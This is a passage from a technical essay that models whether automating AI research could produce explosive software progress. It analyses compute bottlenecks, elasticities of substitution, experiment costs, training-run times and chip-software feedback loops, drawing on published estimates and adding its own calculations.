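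The range that Forethought considers for the product runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a chance of about 60% that it exceeds 1. (Forethought writes it as a single parameter, r_cog, which already includes the weight of labour. Anyone who takes a value of r_cog and multiplies it by 1−γ again will count the shortage of compute twice.)

The same function gives the size of the jump when AI systems first take over. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the labour. The additional researchers multiply the pace by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they get in each other's way. Forethought applies no such penalty to thinking speed, which multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they make software progress about 15 times as fast. If the 900-fold increase had come entirely from additional researchers,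 progress would have been 7.7 times as fast. The initial jump can be large even if the product is below 1 and growth slows from then on.

### The jump at σ = 1

Whitfill and Wu derive a separate condition for each range of σ, and the three differ because labour's share goes to a different place as labour grows without limit:

| Elasticity σ | Labour's share with unlimited labour | Condition for explosive growth |
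|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (complements) | 0 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1−γ | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 (substitutes) | 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

All three conditions have the form φ + λs > 1 and differ only in the final value of s. When the inputs are substitutes, the abundant input comes to dominate and research can continue without additional compute, so the condition is r > 1, as in the baseline model without research compute.

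A tiny change in σ can thus reverse the long-run prediction. Let λ = 1 and φ = 0.5 again, with a compute weight of 0.6. At σ = 1 the sum is 0.9 and growth slows. At σ = 1.01 the compute weight no longer enters the sum, which becomes 1.5, and growth eventually explodes. This difference in σ would have no effect on a real laboratory within any realistic period. At a σ just above 1.01 (ρ = 0.01), labour's share starts at 0.4 and has to rise above 0.5 before growth begins to accelerate, which happens only after A has risen about 4 × 10^17-fold. At ρ = 0.1 the required rise is 58-fold, and at ρ = 0.5, where σ is 2, it is a little more than a doubling.

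For complements, acceleration continues through a larger rise in A as ρ approaches zero. In the earlier example with r = 2 and γ = 0.3, acceleration ended after A rose 4,800-fold at ρ = −0.1. The rise is 23 million-fold at ρ = −0.05 and about 10^37-fold at ρ = −0.01. Whitfill and Wu's condition for complements holds at all three values, but at ρ = −0.01 acceleration would end only far beyond any plausible physical limit on software.

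### How close to zero is close enough

The jump comes from taking two limits in a particular order. If labour goes to infinity first, its share falls to zero for every negative ρ, and moving ρ closer to zero afterwards changes nothing. If ρ goes to zero first, the share is fixed at 1−γ before any labour arrives. No actual laboratory takes either limit. It has a particular ρ and a finite amount of labour, and what matters is how the two combine:

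s / (1−s) = [(1−γ)/γ] · (L/K)^ρ

The Cobb-Douglas function is a good approximation as long as (L/K)^ρ stays near 1. If L/K starts at 1 and K is fixed, a 100,000-fold increase in labour lowers (L/K)^ρ only to 0.89 when ρ = −0.01, but to 0.1 when ρ = −0.2.

In his Forethought post on compute bottlenecks, Davidson compares values of −0.2 and 0. He finds that the choice makes little difference while total cognitive labour is one to three orders of magnitude above the human contribution, but a big difference at five or more. He concludes that compute is unlikely to block a software explosion in its early stages but could well do so later.

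The table below repeats the comparison with γ = 0.5 and adds the growth rate of A. The growth rates are new calculations that use Forethought's median values of λ and φ and assume that A and labour rise together from a starting value of 1.

| ρ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Growth rate with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
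| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 1.78 |
| −0.01 | 3.1 | 30 | 268 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

Davidson's claim of "little difference" holds for research effort over the first order of magnitude. By the third order of magnitude, effort at ρ = −0.2 is one-third of the Cobb-Douglas value, which is hard to call a small difference, and by the fifth it is one-sixteenth.

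The growth rates are clearer evidence against Davidson's view. With these values, acceleration ends after A has risen about fivefold at ρ = −0.2 and 29-fold at ρ = −0.1, whereas in the Cobb-Douglas case it never ends. So a slightly negative ρ can stop the acceleration while progress is still about as fast as the Cobb-Douglas function predicts. This matters less for estimating the speed of progress, because after a thousandfold gain the growth rates at ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.2 differ by a factor of two, which is less than the uncertainty about the initial jump. But for predicting whether there is a runaway process at all, the sign of ρ matters much sooner than Davidson's comparison suggests.

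### When compute grows

So far compute has been fixed while labour has grown. For most of the history of AI research the situation was closer to the reverse, with compute growing much faster than the number of people. In the extreme case the number of human researchers is constant and research compute grows at a steady rate g. Research effort, K^γ · H^(1−γ), then grows at γg. On a path of steady growth A grows at r times that rate:

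growth rate of A = r · γ · g

With r = 2, γ = 0.3 and a fourfold increase in compute every year, A rises 2.3-fold a year (4^0.6). A constant staff can sustain this rate indefinitely because each researcher has more chips every year, which offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If compute and researchers were complements, a fixed staff would also cap research input, at (1−γ)^(1/ρ) · H, and the growth rate of A would eventually fall towards zero however much compute grew.

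Automation changes the formula. Now let all compute, for experiments and for running AI researchers, grow at rate g. Labour is A · K_inf / c, so it grows at g plus the growth rate of A, which we can call a. Research effort grows at γg + (1−γ)(g + a), which simplifies to g + (1−γ)a. Steady growth requires a to equal r times this, so

a = r · [g + (1−γ) · a], and hence a = r · g / [1 − (1−γ)r]

The formula holds only if (1−γ)r is below 1, which is when a software-only acceleration fails. If r = 1.2, γ = 0.5 and the stock of compute doubles every year, A rises about 1.5-fold a year with a constant human staff and eventually eightfold a year after automation. With r = 2 and γ = 0.6, the earlier example of a failed acceleration, the steady rate is ten times the growth rate of compute, so A would rise about a thousandfold a year if compute still doubled yearly. The assumption that r stays constant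 would be very doubtful at that rate, but failing the test doesn't mean slow progress. The steady rate rises without limit as (1−γ)r approaches 1, so the divide between steady growth and acceleration is much less sharp than the test suggests.

Trammell and Korinek obtain the corresponding result for the whole economy, without a separate weight for compute. Before research is automated, technology grows at r times the rate of population growth. Afterwards, it grows at r/(1−r) times that rate, because the machines that do research multiply along with output. If r is about a third, a published estimate for the US economy, technology goes from growing about a third as fast as population to about half as fast. The change is far smaller than in the AI examples because r is much lower.

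In the example with r = 1.2, with λ = 0.6, φ = 0.5 and any initial jump from cheap AI labour left out, the growth rate of A takes about three years and four months to reach half its new steady level. It rises throughout that period, and observers could easily mistake this for the start of a software-only acceleration, but the rise would fade if new chips stopped arriving.

### Jones's case for an elasticity of 1

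There is no algebraic reason for σ to be 1 rather than, say, 0.8 or 1.3. Economists are wary of results that hold only at σ = 1. Trammell and Korinek set aside a scenario in which growth is very fast yet workers keep a constant share of income, because it relies so heavily on this value. The main argument for σ near 1 comes from a theory of how production methods change over time.

*Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (Jones, 2003) addresses a conflict between growth theory and evidence. The growth rate of income per head in the United States had shown no trend for about 125 years, while computers, machine tools and other equipment became cheaper relative to consumer goods. According to a standard theorem, growth can stay steady under those conditions only if production is Cobb-Douglas in the long run. Yet most estimates of the elasticity of substitution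 between capital and labour were below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. The shares of income going to capital and labour also drifted, whereas a Cobb-Douglas function would keep them constant. Denmark's capital share rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 in a quarter of a century, and 22 of 35 American industries had significant trends in their shares.

He argues that the elasticity is low in the short run and 1 in the long run. A production technique works best with a particular mix of machines and workers. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many machines has little use for the extra ones until someone devises a method that suits the new mix. In the short run, output follows the CES function with a negative ρ, centred on the mix the current technique was designed for. In the long run, the economy moves from one technique to another, and the results lie along a Cobb-Douglas curve.

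With a short-run ρ of −0.4 and γ = 0.5, an AI laboratory that suddenly got 1,000 times the labour would at first have 4.9 times its previous research effort. Once it had found methods suited to so much labour, its research effort would rise to 32 times the original level. Labour's share would recover from 6% to 50%, which is enough to restart an acceleration if r is above 2.

It is harder to explain why the long-run elasticity should be exactly 1. Jones describes each technique by two numbers, output per worker (a) and output per machine (b). With L workers and K machines, a technique produces the smaller of a · L and b · K. He assumes that researchers discover techniques at random and that a and b come from independent Pareto distributions, in which the share of values above a threshold falls by the same factor each time the threshold doubles. With a tail exponent of 2, for example, the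 share falls to a quarter.

Jones proves the result with the theory of extreme values, but a rougher argument shows where it comes from. Call the tail exponents m for a and n for b. Among N techniques, the expected number that reach at least a and b is proportional to N · a^(−m) · b^(−n), and the best available techniques lie roughly where this number is 1. To produce Y with nothing left idle, a technique needs a = Y/L and b = Y/K. Putting these in and solving for Y gives

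Y ∝ N^(1/(m+n)) · K^(n/(m+n)) · L^(m/(m+n))

This is a Cobb-Douglas function with a capital weight of n/(m+n). When Jones simulated 300 techniques with m = 4 and n = 2, he got a weight of 0.336, close to the predicted one third. If the theory carries over to AI research, the compute weight γ reflects how rare methods that get much more out of each chip are. When they are very rare, n is large and so is γ.

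The Cobb-Douglas result depends on how ideas are assumed to be distributed. Jones (2005), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, defends the Pareto distribution by pointing out that models of this type need it to produce steady growth. This defence is reasonable for an economy that has grown steadily for more than a century, but weaker for AI research, which has a short record and an uncertain future. The result also depends on a technique's labour savings being independent of its capital savings. Growiec (2006) showed that if techniques that are good at saving labour also tend to be good, or bad, at saving capital, the long-run function can be a CES function with an elasticity other than 1. Such links seem likely in AI research, since a better way of predicting the results of large training runs from small ones might save both compute and researchers'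 time.

Long-run statistics don't settle whether the long-run elasticity of substitution is exactly 1 either. Jones cites a warning from the economist Antràs that estimates close to 1 typically come from studies of trends over time that ignore technological change, which pushes the estimates towards 1. The case for exactly 1 is therefore mostly an inference from steady growth.

### Whether AI research could reorganise in time

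Davidson applies Jones's account to a shorter timescale. He grants that millions of new AI researchers might at first speed up progress only a little. But he suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research to make use of their numbers in days or weeks, whereas an economy takes years or decades to adjust. We might then never notice the period of low elasticity. He offers no measurements to support this. It is most plausible for the parts of research that consist of software, such as the code that launches experiments and the rules for stopping them early, because changing them doesn't require rebuilding factories.

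Davidson adds an extreme example, which he thinks is Ryan Greenblatt's. An unlimited number of AI systems could carry out an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so labour can in principle replace research compute entirely. He accepts that this is infeasible in practice. The example also doesn't apply when the stock of chips is fixed, because the AI systems themselves run on compute, and a laboratory would need far more chips to have them simulate an experiment than to run it directly.

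New research methods need testing as well. If the AI researchers propose to replace large experiments with small ones, someone has to check the small experiments' predictions against the results of large ones, which may take longer than the days or weeks Davidson has in mind. A laboratory with good records of past runs could do part of this work without new experiments, but it would have no records for methods far outside its experience.

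Reorganising once wouldn't be enough, either. In Jones's full 100-year simulation, the mix of capital and labour shifts gradually while research yields nearly a million techniques. In a software-only acceleration, the ratio of labour to compute doubles every time A doubles, and a way of working that suits 1,000 AI researchers per experiment will not suit a million. If progress speeds up, each new ratio arrives sooner than the last, and at some point the laboratory can't find and test new methods quickly enough. It then behaves like a laboratory with a low elasticity until it has methods that suit the new ratio. On that view, the pace of reorganisation limits how fast an acceleration can go, even if σ is 1 in the long run.

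## Whether better algorithms stretch the same compute

Better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If training a small language model takes half the compute it took last year, a laboratory can train twice as many on the same chips. The limits worked out so far assume instead that a fixed stock of chips allows a fixed amount of experimentation. In his Forethought post on bottlenecks, Davidson argues that this effect removes the basis of the compute objection, because research needs experiments, and the number of experiments grows with A even when the number of chips doesn't.

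Whether he is right depends on what limits research. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of research compute, its typical experiment uses 10 units, and A doubles. If research is limited by the number of arithmetic operations, nothing changes, because the laboratory still has 1,000 units. If it is limited by the number of experiments on models of a given capability, each experiment now uses 5 units and the laboratory can run 200 instead of 100. If it is limited by the number of near-frontier experiments, whose size follows the largest training run, each one still uses 10 units and the laboratory can still run only 100.

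### When experiments get cheaper too

Suppose research needs experiments of a fixed capability. Their number is proportional to A · K_res, where K_res is research compute (K in the earlier formulas). AI labour is A · K_inf / c, as before. Doubling both inputs of the CES function doubles its result, so A can come out of the bracket:

F(A · K_res, A · K_inf / c) = A · F(K_res, K_inf / c)

The last factor is constant when the chips are. The research equation becomes

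Ȧ = constant · A^(φ+λ)

so growth accelerates if r > 1, as in the baseline model without research compute. The elasticity σ and the compute weight γ have dropped out of the test. Experiments and labour grow in step, so labour never becomes abundant relative to experiments, however poorly one replaces the other.

In the earlier example with r = 2, γ = 0.3 and ρ = −0.4, growth in A stopped accelerating after A had risen 8-fold, and the growth rate was back at its starting value after a 69-fold rise. If the compute needed per experiment instead falls in inverse proportion to A (and λ = 1), the growth rate after a 69-fold rise is about 8 times its starting value and still increasing.

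This result assumes a single A for training and inference, but a trick that lets AI researchers run on less compute may not reduce the compute needed for experiments, most of which train models. If the two efficiencies have separate returns to research and the inputs are complements, the slower one limits the other, and acceleration lasts only if r is above 1 for both. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, and that nobody knows how similar the returns on inference efficiency are.

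### Near-frontier experiments

Davidson anticipates a reply from the sceptic. Cheaper experiments of a fixed size are not much help if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, say ones that use 1% of the laboratory's compute. Whitfill and Wu define the number of such experiments as

E = x · K_res / K_tra

K_tra is the compute used to train the largest models, so K_res / K_tra is the number of full-size runs that the research compute could support. The factor x, which is at least 1, measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If runs a thousandth of full size reliably predict full-size results, x is 1,000.

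Even the ratio of research compute to training compute is poorly known. Whitfill and Wu use a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Josh You estimates that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which implies that research used about nine times as much compute as final training, enough for about nine full-size runs rather than a third of one.

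A does not appear in the formula because better algorithms increase the effective compute of an experiment and of the largest training run by the same factor, which cancels. As A rises, the number of AI researchers keeps growing but the number of near-frontier experiments does not, so research again has a fixed input. If the inputs are complements, the ceiling on research effort and the stopping rule s > 1/r both apply again.

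Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. They consider it an open question whether experiments do. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at much larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and might get better at it with further research.

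The cancellation also assumes that the laboratory uses every gain in efficiency to make its largest model more capable. The laboratory could instead keep training models of today's capability with less and less compute. The largest run then shrinks to K_tra / A, the number of near-frontier experiments rises in proportion to A, and the condition is r > 1 again. The laboratory would get ever more AI researchers without making any of them smarter, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". Later it could apply its accumulated improvements to one very large run.

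That plan is risky because methods tuned on small runs may fail on the large one. Some innovations also help only at scale, so a laboratory that holds its frontier fixed might never find them. Its AI researchers might also run out of ideas within their ability. Still, a laboratory could follow the plan for some months, at least with the models it uses internally, and the need for near-frontier experiments would not limit it during that time.

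### When experiments gain less than labour

Whitfill and Wu note that a constant x has no effect on the conditions for an explosion. If AI researchers get better at extrapolating from small runs, though, x rises, and the number of useful experiments rises with it. The same could happen if only some discoveries need near-frontier tests. The following extension of Whitfill and Wu's equation covers such intermediate cases; it is a new calculation, not a published result. Let the number of useful experiments grow as A^η, with η between 0 and 1:

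F(A^η · K_res, A · K_inf / c)

At η = 0 better algorithms don't stretch research compute at all, and at η = 1 they stretch it as much as they stretch labour. In between, labour grows faster than experiments. For complements the slower input eventually governs, so research effort ends up proportional to A^η and Ȧ to A^(φ+ηλ). Growth goes on accelerating if φ + ηλ > 1, or

η · r > 1

With r = 1.5, η has to be above two-thirds, which means each doubling of A has to bring at least 1.6 times as many useful experiments.

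This condition describes long-run growth, once labour is very abundant. Before that, a 1% rise in A raises research effort by s + η(1−s) per cent, where s is labour's share of the marginal contribution. Growth accelerates while this figure exceeds 1/r. The table gives results for r = 1.5 (λ = 1, φ = 1/3), γ = 0.3 and ρ = −0.4, starting from one unit of each input.

| η | η · r | Rise in A when acceleration ends | Growth rate at its peak |
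|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5-fold | 1.01 times the start |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 8-fold | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2,200-fold | 2.0 times |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.7 million-fold | 4.6 times |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | never | no peak |

At η = 0.5, doubling A yields only 1.4 times as many useful experiments. The long-run test fails, but growth accelerates until A has risen 2,200-fold. With a fixed number of experiments, the acceleration is too small to notice. In these examples, a moderate fall in the compute needed per useful experiment matters more than the differences between plausible values of σ. The acceleration is still modest, since the growth rate only doubles over the whole 2,200-fold rise.

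No one has measured η. In a research note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* list experiments among several things that might make an acceleration fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Research on a constant stock of compute

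A simpler model of automated research does without the CES function. It lets accumulated ideas raise the effectiveness of each input by its own power of A. With a constant stock of chips, and in the notation used so far, everything except A goes into a constant:

Ȧ = constant · A^(φ + γλη + (1−γ)λδ)

The exponent η again describes how far better algorithms stretch research compute. The new exponent, δ, describes how much those algorithms raise the effectiveness of the AI researchers. Earlier formulas set δ at 1, but it is higher if the researchers also get smarter. Growth accelerates if the total exponent on A is above 1.

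With Forethought's median values for the Cobb-Douglas case (γ = 0.5, λ = 0.6, φ = 0.75), acceleration requires a δ above 0.83 if experiments keep needing the same amount of compute. If η is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.33. δ is probably the hardest number in the exponent to estimate. Other sciences offer no comparison, because a discovery in chemistry doesn't make chemists more effective in the way that a better algorithm improves an AI that does research.

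The case for this model is that a CES function describes how much research a given mix of inputs yields at one moment, but whether growth accelerates depends on how the resulting ideas later affect the inputs. Even if σ is low, so that extra labour adds little on this year's chips, next year's algorithms may get more out of the same chips.

That is a fair objection to anyone who takes the answer directly from a table of ceilings, but it is less fair to Whitfill and Wu, who put the CES function inside a dynamic equation. The disagreement with them is about which inputs A should multiply in that equation. The simpler model is also weak because, like the Cobb-Douglas function, it keeps each input's weight fixed however scarce that input becomes. It therefore cannot represent a growing shortage of experiments relative to labour, which is what the sceptics are worried about.

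### Ten years of scarcer large experiments

Davidson also answers the sceptic with historical evidence. Over the past ten years, he writes, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. He argues that if such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

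Other inputs, most obviously research staff, grew over the same decade. Suppose that the number of near-frontier experiments fell tenfold while labour rose tenfold, with ρ = −0.4. If both inputs had equal shares of the marginal contribution at the start, research effort would have fallen by about 60%. If experiments had a share of only 0.1, because the small field of the time had more compute than it could use, effort would have more than tripled. So the history is evidence against the near-frontier version only if large experiments were already scarce ten years ago.

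The number of near-frontier experiments is also uncertain. A company that raises the cost of its largest model from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size for another $50 million, provided its budget has grown too. The number of near-frontier experiments may therefore have fallen across the world without falling inside any leading laboratory. No good data series exists to check this, so Whitfill and Wu, who use near-frontier experiments in one of their regressions, had to assume a constant ratio of research to training compute.

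However, Davidson's argument is stronger because ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency for GPT-2 rose 700-fold in seven years. If that growth was steady and r was 2, research effort must have risen about 26-fold. But if the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, the shares were equal at the start and ρ was −0.4, effort could have risen at most 6-fold, even with unlimited staff. At least one of these assumptions must be wrong.

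The 700-fold figure may be the weak point. Chan and colleagues warn that compute and software improved together, so gains credited to software may partly have come from, or depended on, larger training runs. Better data may also have helped, perhaps without many large experiments. If compute had not grown, r might have been lower than the record suggests. The past decade is thus good evidence that progress can be fast even as the number of near-frontier experiments falls, when compute, staff and data all grow, but it is much weaker evidence about a laboratory in which only AI labour grows.

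### How long one round takes

Even if better algorithms sufficiently reduce the compute that experiments need, experiments and training runs still take time. Ord calls the time for one round of the improvement loop the "generation time". He proves that a finite-time singularity, where the curve of A has a vertical asymptote, requires infinitely many rounds whose times add up to a finite total and whose gains add up without limit.

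Rounds that keep halving in length, as in Solomonoff's toy model, meet the condition on time. Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total grows without limit. Ord uses two extreme cases to show that the time each round takes matters much more than the gains. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, there is no asymptote even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, adding only 1/n to A each round is enough to produce one.

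A shrinking doubling time does not guarantee a vertical asymptote. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. In the fourth round, A doubles about every 11 days on average. Growth is far faster than exponential, but A stays finite at every date because there are only four rounds a year.

This means that faster thinking alone can't produce an asymptote in AI research. If a round takes three months of design and analysis followed by three months of training, infinitely fast AI researchers would cut it from six months to three. If each round doubles A, the yearly gain would go from fourfold to sixteenfold and stay there.

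Chan and colleagues note that current training runs can take three months or more, which fits poorly with a projection in their supplement. The projection leaves out limits on compute and data, which gives the same condition, r > 1, as assuming that better algorithms stretch both inputs fully. With an r of about 1.4 and a first doubling of A in 4.5 months, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after roughly 17 months. By then, A is doubling about every two weeks, or about six times during a three-month run. For the AI researchers to benefit from these gains in time, laboratories would have to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, or make training runs much shorter. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but consider it unclear how far either can go.

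A laboratory can also use a gain in efficiency to shorten its training runs. After A doubles, it can train a model of the same capability in half the time on the same chips. If A doubled every round and the laboratory put the whole gain into speed, runs of 90, 45, 22.5 days and so on would together take less than 180 days, however many there were. If each round also took five days for checking the model and putting it to work, 20 rounds would take 280 days, and the total would grow without limit as more rounds were added.

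Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration without preventing it. In its simulations, an explosion takes about three times as long with retraining if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Except with very extreme parameter values, the explosion lasts more than ten months in the 100-day case and more than seven in the 30-day case. The paper's theoretical analysis predicts shorter delays because it assumes that training runs are already very short when the explosion starts.

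More chips would not remove the time constraint either. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. The need for coordination also limits how many AI researchers can work productively at once.

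Trammell therefore adds a term to the research equation for "parallelization technology", which allows more work to happen at once. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research inputs grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing a lasting acceleration.

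A minimum generation time would have a similar effect on Ord's loop. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential if each round raises A by the same percentage. The growth rate can keep rising only if the percentage gain per round keeps rising. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, although the loops differ greatly in length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, improving the main training process takes months, and rewriting a model's scaffolding can take seconds. The quickest loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

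## When hardware and algorithms both keep improving

AI laboratories rarely work with a fixed stock of chips for long. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If AI systems also help design chips and earn money to buy more of them, compute grows as part of the feedback loop. AI progress might then accelerate even if it would not with a fixed stock of chips.

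*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) answers its title question by treating the economy as a network in which research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research.

### Two technologies that help each other

The smallest version of the model has two technologies. One is software, measured by algorithmic efficiency A. The other is chip technology, B, the amount of computation that a dollar buys. Each technology gets harder to improve as it advances, but each also helps research on the other:

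growth rate of A = c₁ · B^m₁ / A^d₁

growth rate of B = c₂ · A^m₂ / B^d₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponents d₁ and d₂ are the rates of diminishing returns. A 1% improvement in software lowers the growth rate of software by d₁%, so d₁ is the 1−φ of the research equation. The exponents m₁ and m₂ are the spillovers. A 1% improvement in chips raises the growth rate of software by m₁%, for instance because researchers can run more experiments, and a 1% improvement in software raises the growth rate of chips by m₂%. Growth explodes if the product of the spillovers exceeds the product of the rates of diminishing returns:

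m₁ · m₂ > d₁ · d₂

Suppose the rates of diminishing returns are 1 for software and 0.2 for chips, and both spillovers are 0.5. If chip technology is frozen, the growth rate of software is proportional to 1/A, so A grows linearly. If software is frozen instead, chips do better, but B still grows only as a power of time (eventually the fifth power), which is slower than any exponential. If both can improve, growth explodes because the product of the spillovers (0.25) exceeds the product of the rates of diminishing returns (0.2).

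The products matter because they determine whether the growth rates of chips and software can both rise at once. The growth rate of software rises only if half the growth rate of chips exceeds the full growth rate of software, so chips have to grow more than 2 times as fast as software. The growth rate of chips rises only if half the growth rate of software exceeds a fifth of the growth rate of chips, so chips have to grow less than 2.5 times as fast. When the ratio is between 2 and 2.5, both growth rates rise. If it starts outside that range, one growth rate falls and the other rises until the ratio is inside it. With spillovers of 0.4, both growth rates could not rise at once, because chips would have to grow more than 2.5 times but less than 2 times as fast as software.

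This kind of explosion can take a very long time to arrive. On the path where both growth rates rise in step, software has to improve about 16,000-fold and chips about a billionfold before those rates double. If chips were improving by 40% a year at the start of that path, the singularity would be 89 years away. With spillovers of 1 instead of 0.5, it would be about seven years away.

### The condition for the whole economy

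The full model adds two more channels. General technology covers everything else that makes the economy more productive, and investment turns higher output into more chips. The simplified version derived below assumes a Cobb-Douglas mix of human and AI work in every field.

The amount of AI labour depends on the efficiency of the software, the quality of the chips and the money spent on them. Its growth rate is therefore the sum of the growth rates of A, B and spending. Now suppose AI labour rises by 1%. If AI systems do a share f_A of software research, research effort there rises by f_A%, and A eventually rises by f_A · r_A%, where r_A is the returns to software research. In the same way chip technology rises by f_B · r_B%. General technology rises by f_G · r_G%, which increases output by somewhat more than that, because a richer economy also builds more ordinary machines. If capital receives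 a share κ of income, output rises by f_G · r_G / (1−κ) per cent. Finally, AI systems that do a share f_Y of the work in producing goods raise output by a further f_Y%. If spending on chips keeps pace with output, growth explodes when the original 1% comes back as more than 1%:

f_A · r_A + f_B · r_B + f_G · r_G / (1−κ) + f_Y > 1

For the returns, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use about 1 for software research, 5 for chip research and 0.32 for research in general. With these values and κ at one third, the formula reproduces the thresholds they report:

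| What AI systems automate | Left-hand side, if they do a share f | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 1 · f | about 100% |
| Chip research only | 5 · f | 20% |
| All research and production equally | 7.5 · f | 13% |

By the same formula, automating general research and goods production, but not software or chip research, would require a share of 68%. Chip research matters most because of its high returns, though AI laboratories are automating software research first.

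In a simple simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, full automation of software research combined with 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. In their formula, a singularity occurs when the contributions from all types of research add up to more than 1. Software research contributes exactly 1, and the 5% automation elsewhere adds 0.32, of which chip research accounts for 0.25. The singularity would still occur if the returns to software research fell from 1 to 0.7, but not if they fell to 0.6. Published estimates of these returns range from well below 0.6 to well above 0.7.

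The six-year figure is much less certain than the inequality. The simulation uses unrealistic values for the fraction of output that an economy invests in chips. This fraction affects how soon the chips arrive, but it doesn't appear in the inequality.

### Why the returns to chip research look so high

A value of 5 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort has coincided with five doublings of the computation a dollar buys. No published estimate for AI software is nearly that high. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) takes the same figure from Tom Davidson's earlier work on the growth of AI compute and adjusts it step by step.

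The figure of 5 counts every input to chip research, including laboratories and equipment. If thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, the returns to thinking alone are about 3. A company can use better chips to train a more capable AI system as well as to run more copies of the same one, and on a conservative reading this doubles the benefit, to about 6. The returns have been falling as researchers use up the easier ideas, so the note lowers the figure to 4. It then makes a further, unspecified reduction because experts think today's chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, but the result is still "comfortably above 1".

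Several of these adjustments are guesses, and the note describes itself as rough. The starting figure may also include gains that came from the scale of chip production rather than from research, since manufacturers learn from making chips as well as from studying them. An AI researcher can't speed up this learning without more factories. But the conclusion doesn't require a return of 5. At a return of 3, the share of all research and production that AI systems would have to automate rises from 13% to 18%, and at 1 it is still only 29%.

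Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate the probability that each feedback loop could sustain an acceleration if nobody deliberately slowed it. They put software alone at about 50%, chip technology alone at about 65%, and chip production, in which robots build factories that make more chips and more robots, at 80%. Doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more, so any improvement in robot technology would make growth accelerate unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

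Combining loops improves the odds because their returns add up. The odds are about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three. These chances are not independent, since all three loops would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research.

Every such acceleration eventually slows, so growth follows an S-shaped curve. As chips approach the physical limits of computation, the returns to chip research must fall below 1. The note doesn't estimate how far away those limits are.

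Better chips also take longer to put into use than better algorithms. A company can run a better algorithm on every chip it owns as soon as the algorithm passes its tests, but a better chip design helps only once a factory has made the new chips and someone has installed them. Rapid growth in the stock of chips shortens the wait. If the stock really does grow 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old. If factories instead made the same number of chips every year and each chip lasted five years, 20% would be.

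### More chips for experiments

The condition for the whole economy sets f_A = 1 when software research is fully automated. This assumes that better algorithms increase the experiments a given amount of compute can support by the same proportion as the AI labour it can support. If they don't, software research still depends on the supply of research compute, but that supply can now grow.

The next calculation extends the simplified condition and is not a published result. Let h stand for the terms other than software research, which add up to 0.32 in the six-year simulation. When A rises by 1%, AI labour rises by 1% and compute eventually by h%. The extra compute runs more AI researchers, who bring still more compute, and so on. The rounds add up to h/(1−h) per cent, or about 0.48%. This extra compute helps software research twice, because it runs both experiments and AI researchers, whereas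 the original gain in A helps only the researchers. With a Cobb-Douglas mix and compute weight γ, growth explodes if

r_A · [(1−γ) + h/(1−h)] > 1

With fixed hardware and r_A at 1, any positive compute weight would prevent an acceleration. Here, with 5% automation in the other fields, an acceleration can still occur at a compute weight as high as 0.48, so even this little automation makes up for a fairly serious shortage of experiments.

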